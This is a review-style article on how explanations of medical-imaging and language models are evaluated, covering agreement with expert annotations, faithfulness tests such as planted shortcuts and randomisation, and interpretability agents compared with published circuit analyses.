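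The radiologists' average hit rate was 80.1 per cent, compared with 59.9 for Grad-CAM, 49.7 for GPT-5, 39.1 for GPT-4 and 17.7 for MedGemma. Choosing a cell at random would score 11.9. Grad-CAM covers about 70 per cent of the gap between chance and the radiologists' score, GPT-5 about 55 per cent and MedGemma about 9 per cent.

For some findings, choosing a cell at random is too weak a baseline, because a model can score well by giving nearly the same answer every time. GPT-4 pointed to the centre of the image for nearly every enlarged heart and had a hit rate of 89 per cent. GPT-5 varied its answers more, in line with the real positions, and scored 72 per cent. A radiologist who reviewed the misses found that GPT-5 chose an anatomically implausible place in 6.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 per cent for GPT-4. In one case, both models located a pneumothorax in the shoulder.

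The models were given the finding in advance, so the test measured only whether they could locate it. Their answers are not quite explanations, because the models had made no prediction to explain.

Two other studies found the same weakness in fine detail. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared regions marked by radiologists with maps from seven models that link images with text. The maps located large, well-defined findings reasonably well but did much worse on small or diffuse ones. *CheXpercept* tested 14 models on a series of tasks that six medical experts had reviewed. The models detected lesions adequately, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to judge or correct a lesion's outline.

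The choice of human readers can affect a comparison as much as the choice of model. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists answered the same 80 questions and were right 81, 74 and 59 per cent of the time. A model that scored 70 per cent would have scored higher than one of them and lower than the other two. Their majority answer was right 76 per cent of the time, less often than the best radiologist.

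Researchers can also ask people to rate written explanations instead of comparing them with a reference. In *CheXthought* (2026), evaluators rated step-by-step reasoning about 300 chest X-rays, half of them normal, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Human reasoning averaged 4.67 for covering all the findings, compared with 4.17 for MedGemma 1.5. It averaged 4.84 for how well the reasoning supported the conclusion, compared with 4.37 for GPT 5.2. This method lets two different explanations both score well, which an overlap score against one reference cannot do, but the result depends on what the raters find convincing.

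### Mammograms and two radiologists' boxes

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, asked whether cancers that radiologists find hard to locate are also hard for AI. Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, independently drew boxes around the signs of cancer in 856 cases. They knew that every case contained cancer and, from the pathology reports, which breast it was in. The researchers sorted the cases into four levels by how closely the corners of the two radiologists' boxes matched, then tested two models.

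Both models missed more cancers where the radiologists agreed less. After further training on the study's images, GMIC detected 95.5 per cent of the cancers at the highest level of agreement and 90.8 per cent at the lowest, while GLAM detected 93.2 and 87.5 per cent. A test set restricted to cases with close agreement would therefore make the models look slightly better than they are.

The study provides much less evidence about the saliency maps. Its abstract describes two scores as comparisons between the maps and the radiologists' annotations, but the formulas and the results table compare the two models' maps with each other. One score, SIM, fell from 0.961 at the highest level of agreement to 0.947 at the lowest. SIM compares histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness but ignore their positions, so two maps that highlight opposite sides of a breast could have a perfect SIM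 of 1.

The radiologists disagreed about the location of the cancer in 54 cases. GMIC agreed with at least one of them in 47 of these cases, and GLAM did so in 45. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI could help settle such disagreements. However, counting a match with either radiologist's box gives a map two chances to succeed, and agreement with one radiologist does not show which one was right.

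### Dermatologists' reasons and regions

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, compared the reasons given for a diagnosis as well as the image regions marked. Their model labels the features behind its diagnosis, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and highlights them in a magnified photograph of the skin. They trained it on 3,611 images in which 14 dermatologists, who knew the correct diagnosis, had chosen features from a fixed list and marked their locations.

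A separate group of clinicians then diagnosed images of melanomas and ordinary moles, chose features from the same list and marked the regions that supported their diagnosis. The average Dice score for chosen features was 0.27 between the model and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians.

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because it uses the same score for model-clinician pairs as for pairs of clinicians. The model's features were about as similar to a clinician's as another clinician's were. But this was a very low standard, because the median overlap between two clinicians was close to zero.

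Some of the disagreement came from the diagnosis. The average overlap between the model and a clinician was 0.46 when both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when both diagnosed a mole. The published averages imply an overlap close to zero when the diagnoses differed, as expected, because the list has separate features for melanomas and moles.

The way the researchers combined annotations also lowered the score for moles. They used the union of the features that the dermatologists had chosen for each image, so a feature chosen by only one dermatologist still became part of the reference. One dermatologist had labelled most of the moles "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. The model learned to give this reason for moles more often than any other, and many clinicians in the later test disagreed with it.

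The model's Grad-CAM maps and the regions clinicians marked had an average Dice score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary model without the special training. Chanda and colleagues describe the alignment with clinicians as strong, but here they compare the model with another model, not with a second clinician, so we can't tell whether 0.48 is close to human agreement or far below it. Some improvement was expected, because the training directly rewarded the model for Grad-CAM maps that overlapped with dermatologists' regions.

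Explanations that agreed with clinicians did not necessarily improve their decisions. Clinicians' accuracy was 72.3 per cent when they saw only the model's diagnosis and 73.2 per cent when they also saw its explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant improvement of 2.8 percentage points.

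### Statements about an X-ray and the evidence for them

AI systems also write statements about X-rays and cite reference texts to support them. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic check for such statements. A statement passes only if it matches the patient's radiology report and the cited text supports it. For example, "cardiomegaly is absent" fails if the report describes an enlarged heart or if the cited text doesn't mention the absence of one.

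To create training examples, the researchers used software to label the findings in reports. They also had two language models judge which sentences from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, supported each finding. Two radiologists independently repeated samples of both tasks.

| Task | Agreement between radiologists | Agreement of the automatic method with each radiologist |
|---|---|---|
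| Is the finding present, according to the report? | 97.7% (kappa 0.952) | 96.4% and 95.7% (kappa 0.927 and 0.910) |
| Does this sentence support the finding's presence, its absence or neither? | 71.9% (kappa 0.569) | about 70% to 74% |

The radiologists agreed almost perfectly on what a report said but much less on whether a sentence was evidence for it. They disagreed on 92 sentence-finding pairs. In 89 of these, one radiologist thought the sentence was enough evidence that the finding was present or absent, and the other thought it was not enough for either.

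The language models matched each radiologist about as often as the radiologists matched each other. Among the sentences that the models had accepted as support, both radiologists confirmed 75 per cent of the 150 that another language model had written for the purpose, but only 19 per cent of 43 pairs that used real Radiopaedia sentences from the smallest training set. An overall agreement rate averages over these groups, so it can suggest expert-level judgement without showing this difference.

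The radiologists in this study read only text, not the X-rays. A statement that passes is consistent with the report, but as Fytas and colleagues showed for consolidation, reports and images can lead to different labels.

### Is a kappa of 0.85 expert-level agreement?

In *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, Triqui and Kaid-Slimane (2026) make one of the strongest claims about explanations. They trained a model to separate two neighbouring categories of breast density on mammograms, a task on which radiologists often disagree. They report a kappa of 0.85 between the model's Grad-CAM maps and a consensus of two radiologists, compared with 0.82 between the radiologists. They conclude that the model's performance is comparable to agreement between experts.

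The radiologists looked at 100 finished maps, chosen at random within each density category, and rated how well each one matched the relevant tissue. They did not mark any evidence themselves. One radiologist was a co-author of the study, and the other had no part in developing the model.

| Rating | First radiologist | Second radiologist | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | 52 | 50 | 54 |
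| Partially aligned | 33 | 33 | 31 |
| Misaligned | 15 | 17 | 15 |

The 0.82 therefore measures how consistently the two radiologists judged the maps, not how similar their own annotations would have been. It could be high even if both radiologists judged the maps to be poor.

The meaning of 0.85 is less clear. A heat map does not include a rating of its own alignment, and Triqui and Kaid-Slimane do not explain where the model's ratings came from. If the model's rating were "fully aligned" for every map, it would match the consensus on 54 maps and kappa would be 0.

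The paper also reports 87 per cent exact agreement between the model and the consensus, which is the same as the model's accuracy at classifying breast density. But the 0.85 cannot be the kappa for that classification either, because the published results for each category give a kappa of about 0.74.

Even if the model's ratings were valid, its weighted kappa of 0.85 would not be comparable with the radiologists' unweighted kappa of 0.82. The table implies that the radiologists gave the same rating to about 89 of the 100 maps. If they differed by only one step on the rest, their weighted kappa would be about 0.86 with linear weights or 0.90 with squared weights, either of which is slightly higher than the model's.

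Another mismatch is that the two radiologists made the consensus themselves. If they kept the ratings they agreed on and settled each disagreement by choosing one of their two ratings, each radiologist would match the consensus on about 94 or 95 maps on average, giving an ordinary kappa of about 0.91. A fair comparison with 0.85 would use a third radiologist who had not helped make the consensus.

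Triqui and Kaid-Slimane also compare the 0.85 with published kappas for breast density, which range from 0.58 to about 0.90. Those kappas measure radiologists' agreement on the density category, not whether a heat map highlights suitable tissue.

The ratings are more informative than either kappa. Two radiologists judged that 54 of 100 maps matched the relevant tissue fully, 31 matched it partly and 15 did not match it. Triqui and Kaid-Slimane count the first two groups, 85 per cent of the maps, as clinically acceptable. That figure is hard to judge because dense tissue can fill much of a breast, so a map might land on it by chance. Mixing in maps made for other patients, without telling the radiologists, would show how often maps get good ratings by chance.

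## Does agreement with experts show that an explanation is faithful?

Agreement with experts cannot show by itself that an explanation is faithful to the model. The radiologists who rated the breast density maps could see where the maps were bright, but not what the model had used. Even perfect agreement among annotators would not change this, because their annotations describe the patient rather than the model.

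### Why experts cannot supply the right answer

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with a separate component that learns from human-written explanations how to justify each prediction. The component's justifications may be very plausible, but they need not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of explanations nor human-provided labels. They argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. A test should also work when the model is wrong. For example, if a model detects an effusion in a healthy chest, a radiologist has nothing to outline, but the model must still have relied on something.

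Sometimes experts don't know what to mark even when the model is right. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* examined a model that predicts a patient's sex from a heart recording, a task doctors do not know how to do. The physicians who studied the model's heat maps could not identify any meaningful part of the heartbeat that it consistently responded to.

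*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the human knowledge behind such scores is independent of the model. A radiologist's outline stays the same even if researchers replace the model with one that uses completely different evidence.

Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a method that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the predictions that came with highlighted content words, even though those words had nothing to do with the predictions.

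*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, warns against confusing plausibility with correctness, its term for faithfulness. But plausibility was the most common of the review's twelve criteria, as Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) note in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI means explainable AI). Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used it.

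### Four combinations of model and method

Saporta and colleagues imagine two models that classify chest X-rays equally well. One relies on the disease and the other on a *confounder*, something that accompanies the disease in the data without being part of it, such as a drainage tube. They also imagine two saliency methods, only one of which correctly shows what a model relies on.

| The model relies on | The method reports this | Score against experts |
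|---|---|---|
| The disease | Correctly | High |
| The disease | Incorrectly | Low |
| A confounder | Correctly | Low |
| A confounder | Incorrectly | Usually low, but high if the map happens to highlight the disease |

A low agreement score can result from a bad model, a bad explanation method, or both, so it does not show which one failed. Saporta and colleagues call a good model with a bad method the nightmare scenario, because researchers might reject the model based on a misleading map.

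A low score still carries some information. Suppose that 70 per cent of models rely on the disease and the rest on a confounder, that 70 per cent of methods report correctly, and that the two are unrelated. If a pair scores high only when the model relies on the disease and the method reports correctly, 51 of every 100 pairs score low. In 30 of those 51, the model relies on a confounder. A low score therefore raises the probability of a confounder from 30 to 59 per cent, but it raises the probability of a faulty method by the same amount.

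### A matching map can hide a shortcut

Models can also rely on both the disease and a confounder. Relying on a confounder is called *shortcut learning*. *Mask of Truth* describes a model that used both the heart and pacemakers to recognise enlarged hearts. On an X-ray without a pacemaker, a heat map for such a model could closely match a radiologist's outline of the heart and not reveal the shortcut.

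In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from a chest X-ray model. They found that 95 maps at least partly matched the expected abnormality and 9 showed visible attention to artefacts, so at least 4 did both. All 100 maps were for X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the results don't cover maps for X-rays it misclassified.

Other shortcuts are invisible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that models can exploit differences between hospitals or scanners, and can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. Suppose a model recognises a hospital by the fine texture of its images, and that hospital treats more patients with effusions. That texture runs through the whole image, including the fluid. A map could correctly show that the model relied on pixels at the base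 of the lung, and so match the radiologist's outline, but it would not show that the model used the texture there instead of the fluid.

### What remains after correcting for noise

An annotation score depends on four things: what the model relied on, how well the method reports it, the noise in the annotations and the metric. Let R be a map of what the model relied on and E the explanation. Let T be the true evidence of disease and A the annotation, which is T with the annotators' noise added. The study measures

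score = s(E, A)

where s is the metric, such as IoU or a correlation. Faithfulness is s(E, R), which does not involve the annotators at all. Correcting for noise gives an estimate of s(E, T), the score against the true evidence.

Suppose the explanation has a correlation of 0.50 with the annotation and the ceiling is 0.80. Dividing one by the other gives a corrected correlation of about 0.63 with the true evidence. If the explanation resembles the true evidence only because the model relied on that evidence, then for ordinary linear correlations

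r(E, T) = r(E, R) × r(R, T)

The factor r(E, R) is faithfulness, and r(R, T) is how closely the model's evidence matches the disease. Their product is 0.63. The model may have relied on exactly the right evidence while the explanation method has a faithfulness of only 0.63, or the method may be perfectly faithful while the model's evidence has a correlation of only 0.63 with the disease. Both factors could also be 0.79. Adding annotators makes the estimate of the product more precise but cannot separate the two factors.

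An explanation could match the experts' annotations without being at all faithful to the model. For example, a method that highlights bright, sharp-edged structures in any image will match the experts whenever the disease looks like that, regardless of what the model uses.

Correcting for noise also doesn't settle which metric to use. Saporta and colleagues' effusion map would still score a hit despite very little overlap, so its rating would depend on which of the two was measured.

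### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly if they know what the model relies on. For example, they can add an artificial mark to some training images, check that the model has learned to use it, and see whether the explanation highlights it. They don't need expert annotations for this test because they know which pixels they changed.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained models to recognise enlarged hearts on X-rays from CheXpert. They added one of three marks to training images that showed an enlarged heart, varying the share of these images with the mark from 0 to 100 per cent. The marks were a hospital tag in the corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted band hiding the lower part of the image. They scored explanations only on X-rays where the mark changed the model's answer. The score was the share of the mark's pixels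 that were among the 10 per cent of pixels rated most important.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP hides different combinations of image patches and calculates how much each patch contributes to the model's output. It found tags very well but did poorly on the lines. Attri-Net is a classifier that creates a map for each disease and bases its prediction on these maps. Its results were the most balanced, but it explained its own predictions, while the other methods explained a standard network.

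Gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, did poorly. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, gave the marks similar importance whether or not the model relied on them. In the published examples with a mark, SHAP tended to highlight only the mark, so its maps would score close to zero against a radiologist's outline of the heart.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also checked for false alarms. They planted marks in hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and compared models that relied on a mark with models that did not. Adding the mark switched the models that relied on it to the associated answer more than 85 per cent of the time, and the others less than 10 per cent.

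The table shows the structural similarity between the maps and an ideal map that highlights only a planted tag. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In each cell, the first number is for models that relied on the tag and the second is for models that did not.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
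| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted it almost as strongly when the model did not. For dogs, the plain gradient map was closer to the ideal when the model did not rely on the tag. When the planted signal was a blurred background, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

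Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a model that identifies dog breeds. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants did not clearly reject the models that relied on one, whichever type of explanation they saw. With a warning, the only participants who clearly rejected these models were those shown results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can help confirm a visible shortcut someone already suspects, but are unreliable for discovering an unknown one.

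*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It measures whether explanations from a model with a shortcut follow a different distribution from those of a model without one. However, a person looking at individual maps may not notice a statistical difference between two large sets of them, and researchers who do not know what the shortcut is will rarely have a model without it to compare.

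### Randomising the model

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. According to Sun and colleagues, the 2018 paper *Sanity checks for saliency maps* found that commonly used gradient-based methods failed some basic checks. *RoentMod* (2025) cites findings that saliency maps can stay nearly identical after randomisation, which suggests that they reflect image features such as edges more than the model's decision.

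A map's agreement with expert annotations may depend little on what the model learned. Suppose a map has an overlap (IoU) of 0.35 with radiologists' outlines, and the map from a randomised copy of the model scores 0.30. Training has then added only 0.05 to the score. A map that does change when the model is randomised passes a minimum test, but both maps could still misrepresent the models they explain.

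Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a related problem in trained models. They put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of dog photographs and 20 per cent of cat photographs, and trained models to tell the animals apart. The models' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on both animals, which shows that they used it. They also trained some models on photographs where the watermark was equally common on both animals, and others on photographs without it.

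All five saliency methods in the study gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of how the model had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

The maps may not have been entirely wrong, because a pixel can influence a prediction without containing information about the right answer. The AUC of the models trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their output.

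Another experiment is harder to reconcile with faithfulness. Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones, and retrained the models. The models classified about as well as before, but two of the explanation methods now gave the area less importance when it had a watermark than when it did not. This suggests that these methods respond strongly to the pixel values themselves. The study did not test Grad-CAM, the usual method in radiology, so its figures may not apply to that method.

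### Deleting the evidence

Researchers can test an explanation of an ordinary model by deleting parts of the model's input. If a heat map is faithful, deleting the parts it rates most important should change the prediction, and deleting the least important parts should not. For text, DeYoung and colleagues use two scores based on the rationale, the words the explanation selects as important. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed, and *sufficiency* measures how much confidence remains when the model sees only the rationale.

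Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. Suppose a model gives a 0.95 probability of an enlarged heart for an X-ray that shows a pacemaker. The probability falls to 0.93 if researchers cover the pacemaker, 0.92 if they cover the heart and 0.10 if they cover both. Covering only one lowers the probability by at most 0.03, so each seems almost irrelevant, even though covering both lowers it by 0.85.

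Deletion can also produce images unlike anything in the training data. If the model classifies a black rectangle over the lung as an abnormality, its prediction changes because of the rectangle, not the missing tissue. *RoentMod* instead generates realistic modified X-rays to test for shortcuts. But editing can also introduce unintended changes that affect the prediction, and the paper notes that an earlier technique was prone to hallucinations.

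Sufficiency also favours longer rationales, as with Kamp and colleagues' union rationales.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model. They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Should explanations aim to be plausible?

Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should not choose or train explanation methods for plausibility. They worry about *misleading explanations*, which are plausible explanations of wrong predictions. If researchers switch to a method that gives more plausible explanations but keep the same model, the model makes the same mistakes, but more of them come with a convincing explanation.

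They tested this with 16 methods that explained how a model graded brain tumours on MRI scans. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger percentage of misleading explanations, but much of this correlation follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 scans. A method that produces plausible maps for half of all scans, whether or not the model is right, gives 5 misleading explanations. One that does so for 80 per cent of scans gives 8. In both cases, 10 per cent of the plausible maps accompany a mistake, so a doctor who sees a plausible map is no more likely to be misled by the second method.

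More seriously, a plausible map may be weak evidence that the prediction is right. Jin and colleagues report finding no statistical difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions in their earlier work on two medical tasks. In another analysis, they found low to moderate correlations, around 0.3 to 0.4, between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions.

Plausible maps may nevertheless persuade doctors. In an experiment, 35 neurosurgeons rated how well each map matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.5 out of 10 when the doctor's final decision agreed with the AI, and 3.8 when it did not. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was and still found an effect. But a doctor who had already reached the same diagnosis as the AI would probably agree with it anyway and like its map, so the map's influence may be smaller than it appears. *Explainability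 and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* also warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when maps match clinical intuition.

Other researchers defend plausibility as a goal. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people cannot understand an explanation unless it is plausible, and cannot use one they do not understand. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps plausibility as a criterion because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may gain more from an explanation that fits their context and knowledge than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm.

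These are good reasons to measure plausibility. A clinician has minutes to decide whether to act on a prediction, and a map that points to a recognisable sign gives them something to check. But plausibility is not always necessary for understanding. Anyone can understand a map that highlights a hospital tag, even though the tag is implausible as medical evidence. These arguments also don't make plausibility a measure of faithfulness, and *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* itself distinguishes the two.

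Jin and colleagues also see some value in plausibility. If the explanation method stays fixed while training changes the model, closer agreement with experts can mean that the model has learned better evidence. In *Attri-Net* (2024), for example, the classifier learned to use a planted text tag, which was visible in its explanation for enlarged hearts. After the researchers trained it with guidance on its explanations, the new explanation indicated that it depended less on the tag.

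Jin and colleagues also suggest rewarding methods whose explanations are plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong, since these would help doctors catch mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical method, with its random words and punctuation, would do well by this standard despite being unfaithful. Jin and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a separate minimum requirement.

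### When agreement is evidence of faithfulness

Agreement with a reference is good evidence that an explanation is faithful when researchers know what the model relies on. In the planted-shortcut tests, the reference marks a shortcut that the researchers added themselves, and they have checked that it changes the prediction. An expert's outline could also be used as such a reference if similar tests showed that the model relied on the outlined region and little else.

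Agreement can also help to compare methods that explain the same model. The factor r(R, T), which describes how closely the model's evidence matches the disease, is then the same for every method. If this factor is above zero and the maps resemble the true evidence only through the model, the method with the highest r(E, T) is also the most faithful. Randomisation can show that the second condition fails, because a map that still matches the experts after randomisation must resemble the true evidence for some reason other than the model.

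If a model relies on different evidence than experts do, ranking explanation methods by their agreement with experts can put a less faithful method first. Suppose a model detects effusions mainly from the drainage tubes visible on X-rays. One method highlights the tube, and another highlights the base of the lung on every X-ray. The second method will agree better with radiologists, although the first is more faithful.

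Disagreement with experts can be a useful clue that a model relies on a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that accuracy often fails to expose a shortcut because the test data contain it too. Clark and colleagues discuss a well-known case involving a model that distinguished horses from cars. A heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class. Their own results suggest that the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not used it. The map was still a good reason to investigate, and adding the watermark to other photographs would test whether the model used it.

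| Claim | Can an annotation study support it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation resembles what experts regard as the evidence | Yes | A human benchmark, to judge how close the match is |
| The explanation shows what the model relied on | Not by itself | Deletion or editing tests on the same model |
| One method is more faithful than another for this model | Sometimes | Evidence that the model relies at least partly on the annotated region, and that the methods match it only through the model |
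| The model may be using a shortcut | Yes, as a suspicion | A test that adds or removes the suspected feature |
| The model uses no shortcut | No | Tests for specific shortcuts, and data in which the usual confounders are absent |

*AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs* used Grad-CAM to see whether a model consistently focused on anatomically plausible regions. The paper describes this as an exploratory check that could not prove which features the model used or fully rule out shortcuts.

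## Does the same problem arise for explanations of a model's internal parts?

The same problem arises, but researchers seldom measure it because most published descriptions of a model's parts come from a single research team. These explanations describe what a component does instead of marking a region of an image. A component can be a *neuron*, a single unit that produces a number (its *activation*) for each input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, that rewrites a layer's activity as a larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. In language models, an *attention head* copies information from earlier words to the current one. A *circuit* is a set of components that perform a task together.

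Large models have too many components for people to study one by one, so researchers are building systems that describe the components automatically. They often score a system by how well it reproduces human descriptions.

### An agent that repeats published research

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its results with six published circuit analyses. The best known analysis covers indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the small language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The reference for this task consists of 18 attention heads in six groups. For example, the heads in one group detect that "John" appears twice, and those in another copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

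The agent studied one component at a time, starting from 20 example prompts. It could look up which words a head attended to and which next words the head's output favoured. It could also replace a component's output with the output that component produced on a different prompt and see how the model's prediction changed, a technique called *activation patching*. After each round, the agent proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions.

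A judge model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit. The study used three scores, one of which did not involve the judge.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Component functionality accuracy | Share of components whose description the judge matches to the right published group |
| Cluster functionality accuracy | Share of components in each of the agent's groups that belong to the published group the judge chose for it, averaged over groups |
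| Component assignment accuracy | Share of components that the agent and the experts put in the same group, after pairing the groups in the most favourable way |

The agent did fairly well but rarely matched the experts perfectly. A simpler version, in which Claude described each component from a fixed set of results, did about as well.

These scores need a floor, as overlap scores do. In the circuit that tracks which object is in which box, the published analysis puts 40 of the 64 heads in a single group, so an agent that gave every head that group's description would score 62.5 per cent for component functionality. Each circuit also has only one reference analysis, so there is no second human team's score to compare with the agent's.

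### When the published description is doubtful

Some disagreements with the experts were not clearly the agent's mistakes. An earlier analysis had labelled head 2.6 of the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of them. This suggests that the label is incomplete, though it does not quite refute it, because the label described the head's role in the IOI task rather than in all text.

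The box-tracking circuit raises similar doubts. Its largest group, the 40 "value fetcher" heads, are supposed to find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. In their figures, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. For five heads, the output favoured a wrong object from the prompt in more than half of them.

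However, replacing a head's output with its output from another prompt rarely made the correct answer more likely. Even for the worst head, it raised the correct object's probability by at least 1 per cent in only 18 per cent of examples. Most of these heads therefore don't seem to interfere with the correct answer, but many don't do what the group's label describes either. The label may still be accurate for the group as a whole.

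An agent that describes such a head accurately loses points. The same happens to a saliency map that avoids a radiologist's stray mark.

### Could the agent have remembered the answers?

Published circuit analyses may be in a language model's training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed at least 16 of the 18 heads under the right role. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. But Claude's output during the analysis never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms, so the problem would have been easy to miss.

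The researchers tested how much the system relied on its experiments by mixing the results with randomly shuffled copies. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70 per cent, then fell substantially, so memory alone cannot explain the scores. It is harder to tell why accuracy was stable at lower levels, because Claude may have relied on memory or may still have detected the pattern despite the noise.

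Claude did not recognise the box-tracking study, but it guessed a similar mechanism from one example prompt. A sensible guess can therefore get a good score, and evaluators who compare final descriptions cannot tell it apart from careful research.

### Swapping components that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert descriptions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they separately exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends and the weights that determine what it copies. They measured how much each exchange changed the model's next-word probabilities on 40 examples and used the average change as the distance between the two heads.

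They then calculated a *silhouette score* for each way of grouping the heads. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. For example, if a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, the score is 0.20. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average score over all heads.

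| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups (mean) | Simpler version's groups (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones every time, which is good evidence that they reflect something real in the models. But even their best score is far from 1, and for the colour task they score no higher than the automated groups.

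The test checks only which heads belong together, not what each group does, so the scores would stay the same even if every group had the wrong description. It also cannot settle the dispute about head 2.6, because the published analysis puts that head in its own group, which leaves no other head to swap it with. Two heads that hardly affect the predictions may look interchangeable even if they do different things. A model that has memorized the published groups would also score well. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that does not solve all the problems they found.

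### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid a doubtful reference is to build models whose components have known roles. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small models trained to carry out short programs, such as calculating what share of the letters so far are "x". The training ties each step of the program to a particular component, so the researchers could read the roles of all 163 components from the programs. They left out IOI because the language model agents might remember it.

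Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests that hypothesis by intervening on the component. It can try up to three hypotheses per component. It then chooses one of five role categories, writes a description and infers the overall task. Two models scored each description from 0 to 1, and the researchers used the lower score. They also tried the agent on ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that are involved in adding three numbers.

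| Model behind the agent | Right category | Description quality | Right task | Llama components described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 6 of 10 |
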